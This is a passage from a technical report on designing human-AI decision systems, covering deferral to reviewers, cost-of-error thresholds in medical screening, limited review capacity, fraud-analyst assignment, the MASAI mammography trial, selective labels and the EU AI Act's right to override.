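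Above 0.1, the recommendation is wrong if the patient is healthy. Review costs 0.3 + 0.2 × (1 − p) and flagging costs 1 − p, so review is cheaper when

p < 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625.

The same formulas give the best review region for other shares.

| Share of wrong recommendations that the reader follows | Review from | Review up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.033 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.042 | 0.625 |
| 40% | 0.056 | 0.50 |
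| 60% | 0.083 | 0.25 |

The region shrinks from both sides towards 0.1 and disappears when the reader follows two thirds of the wrong recommendations. If the reader follows 20% of them, a clinic that kept the old edges would lose at most 0.06 on any patient, so a small error in the assumption about the reader's behaviour does little harm here.

The choice of recommendation matters much more. If the tool uses the default cutoff of 0.5, it labels a patient with a 40% chance of disease "healthy" before the reader reviews the case. Review then has an expected cost of 0.3 + 0.2 × 9 × 0.4 = 1.02, while flagging the patient without review would cost 0.60. Expected cost is lowest when readers review patients whose probability of disease is from 0.042 to 0.25 or from 0.5 to 0.625, and the tool automatically flags those from 0.25 to 0.5.

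A reader swayed by the recommendations also changes what a tailored loss should target. With a perfect reader, all the weight is at the edges of the review region, 9 at the lower edge and 1 at the upper. With a reader who follows 20% of wrong recommendations, the weights are 7.2 at 0.042, 0.8 at 0.625 and 2 at 0.1, where the recommendation changes. An error inside the review region now matters if it moves the score across 0.1. A developer can represent this by adding a third curve to the tailored loss, but class weights can't represent it because they have only one threshold.

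Hiding the recommendation would remove its influence but may cause other errors. If the reader then missed 11% of sick patients, to match the 11-point rise among the clinicians, review would cost 0.3 + 0.99p and would be the best option for p between 0.037 and 0.35. With these figures, the clinic should hide the recommendation for reviewed patients with p below about 0.17 and show it for those above. The cutoff depends on numbers from two experiments, but a clinic could measure both effects with its own readers.

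### The same accuracy on a different mix of cases

People tend to make more mistakes on the cases the model gets wrong. When participants in the Serengeti experiment saw no prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that 69 physicians were also less accurate on cases the AI got wrong, even when they didn't see its answer.

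Reviewers' average accuracy across all cases can greatly overstate their accuracy on deferred ones. In the data that Bondi and colleagues used to design their deferral rule, volunteers had labelled 96.1% of the photographs correctly. The experiment's participants, who were different people and saw only difficult photographs, were right about 60% of the time. Deferral rules that estimate accuracy separately for each kind of case already allow for this difference.

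The assumption fails only if people's accuracy changes on the same kind of case. The deferral message caused such a change, raising accuracy by 3.5 points on comparable photographs. Evidence about workload is weaker. In the blood-clot study, the average radiologist's monthly number of scans rose from 5.3 to 10.4, while the time per scan and patient deaths stayed about the same. But the tool only moved suspicious scans to the front of the queue and didn't remove the easy ones. Deaths are also a crude measure of whether radiologists read each scan correctly.

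If people's accuracy changes under deferral, a separately trained system is easier to repair than a jointly trained one. The developer can collect new decisions under deferral and refit only the model that predicts whether the person will be right. Joint training may have made the classifier less accurate on cases left to people, so the classifier needs retraining as well. The decoupled surrogate of Montreuil and colleagues avoids most of this problem because its class probabilities don't depend on who else could take the case.

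### Whether a rough model of behaviour is better than none

A developer who ignores how reviewers behave still relies on an assumption about it, usually that they will make the best use of an accurate score. The radiologist experiment contradicts that assumption, so a rough model based on measured behaviour could be an improvement even if some details are wrong.

The best evidence for this defence comes from the fact-checking experiment. Agarwal and colleagues showed people calibrated probabilities from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and measured how often people judged a statement correctly at each probability. They then used this single curve, without modelling trust, effort or reasoning, to predict people's accuracy under designs they hadn't yet tried.

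The curve shows where to automate. If the AI is 95% sure of its answer, but people who see that figure are right only 88% of the time, the software should decide. The curve also shows whether to simplify the display. Suppose people are right 70% of the time when they see a probability of 0.5, and 82% when they see 0.9. Showing 0.7 for an equal mix of these cases would help only if people who saw that figure were right more than 76% of the time, the average of the two rates. In the experiment, people's accuracy at merged figures fell below this kind of average, so the full probability was the best display.

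In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) tested five designs in a second round. They planned for 2,000 participants, each assessing eight statements under each design. The predicted accuracy of each design was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The best design automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the rest to people along with the AI's probability. Hiding the probability on those cases made no detectable difference.

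This was also a more direct test of the assumption about the mix of cases. Two of the designs gave people only the cases the AI was uncertain about, and a curve measured on the full mix still predicted their accuracy. But eight statements are too few to show the effects of weeks of difficult work.

Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. People would still receive a substantial share of the cases, though far fewer than before, and the best combination of people and model would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The estimate assumes that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. Responses can change, as they did when the radiologists rejected 30% of alerts in one year and 12% in the next, which is a reason to measure the curve again.

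The experiment tested routing and displays, not training. For training, the main support is Mahmood and colleagues' experiment, in which a crude assumption about confidence led to a seven-point gain with live participants. Amin and colleagues' reliance model is more detailed but has no such support.

A developer could put measured response curves into the training loss, with separate curves for sick and healthy patients. The curves would be valid only while the scores stayed calibrated, because people's responses depend on how reliable the displayed probabilities have been. Bansal and colleagues' objective rewards overstated confidence, so training on it would undermine the curves it relied on. It would be safer to train on log-loss or a tailored loss, recalibrate, and use the curves to choose which cases go to people and what those people see.

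## Whether costs and review capacity can be known in advance

A developer can measure how people respond to a score, but someone has to decide what an error costs. They can wait until the classifier is in use to decide this if they use ex post adjustment, but they must decide before training begins if they use class weights, tailored losses or team training.

### Putting a number on an error

Few doctors could say offhand how many times worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy, so researchers often ask them instead when they would do a biopsy. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. This doctor accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so the threshold is 10% and a miss is nine times as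 bad as a false alarm, as in the screening example. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies the same arithmetic to a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer was at least 20%, which makes a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy for him.

Another method is to ask physicians about regret. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* has them rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to give a necessary treatment, and uses hypothetical answers of 50 and 70 from two physicians. If both rated their regret over giving an unnecessary treatment at 10, their thresholds would be 0.17 and 0.125.

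*A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) infers thresholds from the treatments physicians recommend, because physicians are poor at estimating probabilities. Mistakes in those recommendations then become part of the estimated cost. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes using disagreement between annotators to give each case its own cost. But disagreement shows how ambiguous a case is, which may have little to do with how much harm an error would cause.

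Thresholds can also change while people's values stay the same. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients, so it is worth taking if the risk of a heart attack is 10% or more. If another drug lowered the risk by a fifth, with the same side effects, the threshold would fall to 5%.

### Why experts disagree

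Daymont, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Variability of physicians’ thresholds for neuroimaging in children with recurrent headache*, surveyed Canadian specialists, 114 of whom answered the main question. They asked the specialists to imagine writing a guideline and to decide whether children with a given risk of treatable disease should routinely have a brain scan. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio that a recommendation to scan implies.

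| Risk | Physicians who would scan | A miss is at least this many times as bad as an unnecessary scan |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 93% | 24 |
| 1% | 54% | 99 |
| 0.4% | 25% | 249 |
| 0.01% | 4% | 9,999 |

The survey told the physicians the risk, so they were disagreeing about costs rather than probabilities. At a risk of 1%, 39% of community paediatricians would recommend a scan, compared with 67% of other specialists. The physicians also disagreed about what should count as a cost. About 72% thought the expense to society should matter and 52% thought the family's preferences should, but neither belief predicted who would recommend a scan.

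The exact percentages are uncertain because only 35% of the physicians contacted responded, and those who replied to the first email were more willing to scan at 1% than those who replied later. Still, if a developer had asked two of these physicians for a cost ratio, one answer could have been several times the other.

Patients and the public may also have different priorities. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) used an online choice experiment to find out how many false positives, false negatives and overdiagnoses people in the UK would accept for a given benefit.

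### A miss at 4 or 19 instead of 9

In the screening example, a false alarm costs 1 and a review costs 0.3. The table shows how the decision threshold and the review region change with the cost of a miss.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold without a reader | Review region, perfect reader | Review region, reader misses 1 sick patient in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.075 to 0.70 | 0.079 to 0.58 |
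| 9 | 0.10 | 0.033 to 0.70 | 0.035 to 0.48 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.016 to 0.70 | 0.017 to 0.36 |

If the reader is perfect, changing the cost of a miss moves only the lower edge of the review range. The upper edge separates review from flagging, and no sick patient is missed under either option, so the cost of a miss doesn't affect that edge. If the reader sometimes misses the disease, the upper edge moves as well.

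Understating the cost of a miss is more dangerous than overstating it. If a miss really costs 19 but the clinic uses 9, it clears patients with probabilities between 0.016 and 0.033 whom it should have sent to the reader. Just below 0.033, clearing a patient has an expected cost of 0.63, compared with 0.30 for review. If a miss costs 4 and the clinic uses 9, it reviews patients it should have cleared, but this wastes at most 0.17 per patient.

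A human reader also reduces the harm from a wrong estimate of the cost of a miss. For example, a false alarm might cost 1 and a miss 19, while a clinic with no reader assumes a miss costs 9. The clinic would then clear patients whose predicted risk is just below 0.1, at an expected cost of about 1.90 each, when flagging them would cost about 0.90.

A clinic that is unsure of the cost should therefore choose a figure towards the high end, provided its reader has time for the extra cases. In screening, there may be many extra cases, because most patients have low probabilities.

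### Judging a model over a range of costs

If nobody can agree on one threshold, a developer can check whether a model is useful at all the plausible ones. The usual measure in medicine is net benefit at a threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / patients) − (false positives / patients) × t/(1 − t).

In a hypothetical study from Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men with a raised blood marker have high-grade prostate cancer. A further test finds 40% of these cancers and clears 90% of the other men. At the thresholds where a miss counts 19, 9 or 4 times as much as a false alarm, the formula gives these results.

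| Threshold | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy if the test is positive | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.125 | 0.018 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.030 is equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Using the test is better than biopsying every man only at thresholds above about 7%, so doctors who are very worried about missing a cancer shouldn't use it.

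A decision curve plots net benefit across the plausible thresholds. In the same example, a prediction model has the highest net benefit at every threshold above 2% or 3%. Doctors whose thresholds range from 5% to 20% can therefore agree to adopt the model without agreeing on how harmful a missed cancer is. They still need their own thresholds to decide which patients to biopsy.

Decision curves can cross within the plausible range, and then the developer needs some kind of average. Flores and colleagues propose a bounded version of squared error:

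1. Choose the lowest and highest plausible thresholds.
2. Raise any score below this range to its lower end, and reduce any score above the range to its upper end.
3. Calculate the squared error.
4. Subtract the squared error of a perfect forecast adjusted in the same way.

The result is proportional to the average decision cost over the range. With a range from 0.05 to 0.20, a sick patient adds a penalty of 0.26 if the score is 0.05 or less, 0.17 if it is 0.10, and nothing if it is 0.20 or more. Scores of 0.001 and 0.04 get the same penalty because the tool would miss the patient at every plausible threshold. Flores and colleagues define a bounded log-loss similarly. They prefer a simple range to the Beta curves of Zhu and colleagues because clinicians can't easily say how spread out such a curve should be.

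One test of the measures compared four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but recommended risk thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%, which implies that a miss is between 32 and 59 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. One model, trained with an internal threshold of 2%, had the worst ordinary log-loss of the four, at 0.193 compared with about 0.155 for the others. But it had the best bounded log-loss over the range from 1.66% to 3%, at 0.0123 compared with 0.0153.

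Poor calibration in the other three models may explain part of this gain. Their bounded scores were the same to three significant figures, although their AUCs ranged from 0.574 to 0.606. This would happen if their predictions for nearly every woman fell on the same side of the range, and recalibration might have fixed it.

Researchers rarely use measures of this kind. Flores and colleagues surveyed conference papers and found that fewer than 15% of those on binary classifiers reported a proper scoring rule. Researchers at the health conference favoured AUC.

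### When reviewers are scarce

So far, the clinic could buy any number of reviews at 0.30 each, but in practice it has a fixed number of readers. The table shows how much each review saves if the tool can flag patients on its own and if only a reader can. The figures are for a day with 1,000 patients, a miss cost of 9 and a perfect reader.

| Probability of disease | Patients | Saving if the tool can flag | Saving if only a reader can flag |
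|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 700 | None | None |
| 0.05 | 150 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 40 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 0.30 | 3.30 |
| 0.80 | 10 | None | 6.90 |

If the tool can flag patients, the clinic would ideally review 290 patients. If the readers only have time for 120, they should review the groups at 0.10 and 0.20, and the tool should clear the patients at 0.05 and flag those at 0.40. The shortage has the same effect as raising the cost of a review from 0.30 to between 0.60 and 0.80.

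If only a reader can flag patients, anyone the readers don't reach is in effect cleared, so they should start with the highest scores. With time for 120 patients, they get partway through the group at 0.10, and with time for 60, only partway through the group at 0.20. The cutoff now depends on how many patients they have time to review, and the cost of a miss no longer affects who is reviewed. With time for 120, they review the same patients whether that cost is 4 or 19.

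A loss tailored to the ideal lower edge of 0.033 would then make the model most accurate for patients nobody has time to review. If the number of readers changes from day to day, it's safer to train on log-loss or on a tailored loss broad enough to cover the likely cutoffs.

Limited review capacity also changes how to compare models. When the number of reviews is fixed, Flores and colleagues show that net benefit ranks models in the same order as the share of reviewed cases that are positive. When the number varies, they recommend AUC. For most of the decisions they consider, acting on one case doesn't prevent acting on another, and for those they recommend proper scoring rules.

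Choosing a workload also implies a cost of a missed case. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* describes a simulation in which software ruled out mammograms with low scores. Raising the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.20 increased the number of mammograms that nobody had to read from 41,127 to 85,220. Missed cancers, by the highest of three counts, rose from 49 to 223. The higher cutoff missed one more cancer for every 253 additional readings saved, so a clinic that chose it would be treating a missed cancer as no worse than 253 readings.

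### Workload limits in fraud detection

Most deferral methods add a penalty for using a person's time, but a penalty can't guarantee that an analyst receives no more than 50 cases today. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system whose workload limits a bank can change without retraining. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another predicts whether a given analyst would be right about a case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once. Training requires only one analyst's decision per case.

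Assigning a whole batch at once helps because the best analyst for one case may be more useful on another. For example, two analysts might have time for one case each. On case 1, analyst A would be right with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.90. On case 2, A's probability is 0.90 and B's is 0.60. A system that takes the cases in order gives case 1 to A and case 2 to B, for an expected 1.55 right answers. Swapping the cases raises this to 1.80.

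Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided the alerts between the analysts and the classifier. The table gives the cost of errors per 100 cases, counting each missed fraud as 1. The earlier method assigns cases one at a time and uses a separate model for each analyst.

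| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Random assignment | Earlier method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF reduced costs by a reported average of 8.4%. It was clearly better than the earlier method in five of the six settings. In the first row, it did no better than random assignment, probably because its predictions of which analyst would be right were worse than chance at that cost ratio. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the solver and how much from modelling the analysts together. Real analysts might be harder to predict than the simulated ones.

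The alert setting affects both how many alerts analysts have to review and what share of them are frauds. When the alert model flagged 15% of legitimate applications instead of 5%, that share fell from about 1 in 9 to 1 in 17.

Alves and colleagues argue against joint training because, if several analysts are off sick, the classifier has to decide cases it was trained to leave to them. They also warn that a system like theirs could lower the best analysts' performance figures by sending them the hardest cases. Giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases would allow a fairer comparison.

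In a continuous queue, each deferred case can also delay later ones. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show that the system should defer when the probability that the model is right is below

1 − (cost of deferral, including extra waiting) / (cost of an error).

If an error costs 1 and deferral costs 0.2 when the queue is empty, the system should defer answers with less than an 80% chance of being right. If a backlog raises the cost of deferral to 0.5, it should defer only those below 50%. In a test with a language model answering medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts finished each case before the next arrived, but reduced costs when they worked more slowly.

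### Fewer readings in breast screening

The best evidence on triage in practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography screening in Sweden. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could see the software's findings.

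*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group had a single reader and that the number of readings fell by 44.3%. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round, or within two years.

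| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so. The 20% limit was a judgement about how many extra interval cancers would be acceptable in return for less work.

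In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that software can safely clear women on its own. It also can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of showing radiologists the software's findings.

A software update can change which women a clinic sends to a second reader, even if the clinic keeps the same cutoff. In the comparison of software versions, the newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version, which MASAI used.

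### Outcomes that nobody sees

Counting interval cancers gave the MASAI researchers some evidence about women whom the radiologists had cleared. Many organisations learn the outcome only when they make one particular decision. For example, a bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it lends the money. This is called the selective labels problem, and it can distort estimates of how good people's overrides are.

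Suppose a tool recommends refusing 1,000 loan applicants, 30% of whom would default. Loan officers override the tool for 200 applicants they have good reason to trust.

| Officers' decision | Applicants | Would default | Does the bank see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 200 | 10% | Yes |
| Refuse | 800 | 35% | No |

The bank's records show that the officers were right about 90% of the cases with a known outcome. But 65% of the people they refused would have repaid, so if both kinds of error count equally, the officers were right about only 46% of all 1,000 applicants. A deferral system trained on the records would greatly overestimate the officers' accuracy and hand them too many cases. A risk model trained on the same records would learn a default rate of 10% for applicants like these, when the real rate is 30%.

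Cost estimates can be wrong for the same reason. If officers approve risky applicants only for small loans, the average recorded loss might be $2,000, even though the people they refused had asked for $10,000. The bank would then underestimate the cost of a miss and set its refusal threshold too high.

The same problem limits the evidence on overrides in the blood-clot and child-welfare studies. The blood-clot study had outcomes only for patients who returned for a scan, and the child-welfare study had them only for families that staff had decided to investigate.

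A system that learns while in use can make the problem worse. Saketos and colleagues study one that finds out whether the model was right only when it defers a case. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, and deferral is worthwhile when accuracy is below 75%. There is a 13% chance that the first four answers an expert checks are all correct. A system that treated this record as the model's true accuracy would stop deferring at that confidence level, and would then get no more feedback to correct the error.

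They solve this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy. With 50,000 cases to come, four right answers out of four give a lower estimate of only about 4%, so the system keeps deferring. The model would need 46 right answers in a row before the estimate reached 75%. The method assumes that experts are always right, so it can't correct a mistaken estimate of human accuracy.

A random sample of decisions gives a more direct check. A bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and use their repayment records to estimate what the officers get wrong, though this would cost money. A hospital couldn't randomize treatment this way, but it could give a random sample of cleared patients a second reading or a follow-up test.

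### The legal right to override

Even if the costs favour automatic decisions, the law may require that a person can step in. The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override the output. The article also mentions the risk that people will rely too much on the output.

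The Act doesn't require a person to review every case, but organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A bank that lets software refuse most loan applications will therefore need staff who can reverse a refusal, and should include their time when it estimates how many cases its reviewers can handle. The Act's credit category excludes software for detecting financial fraud.
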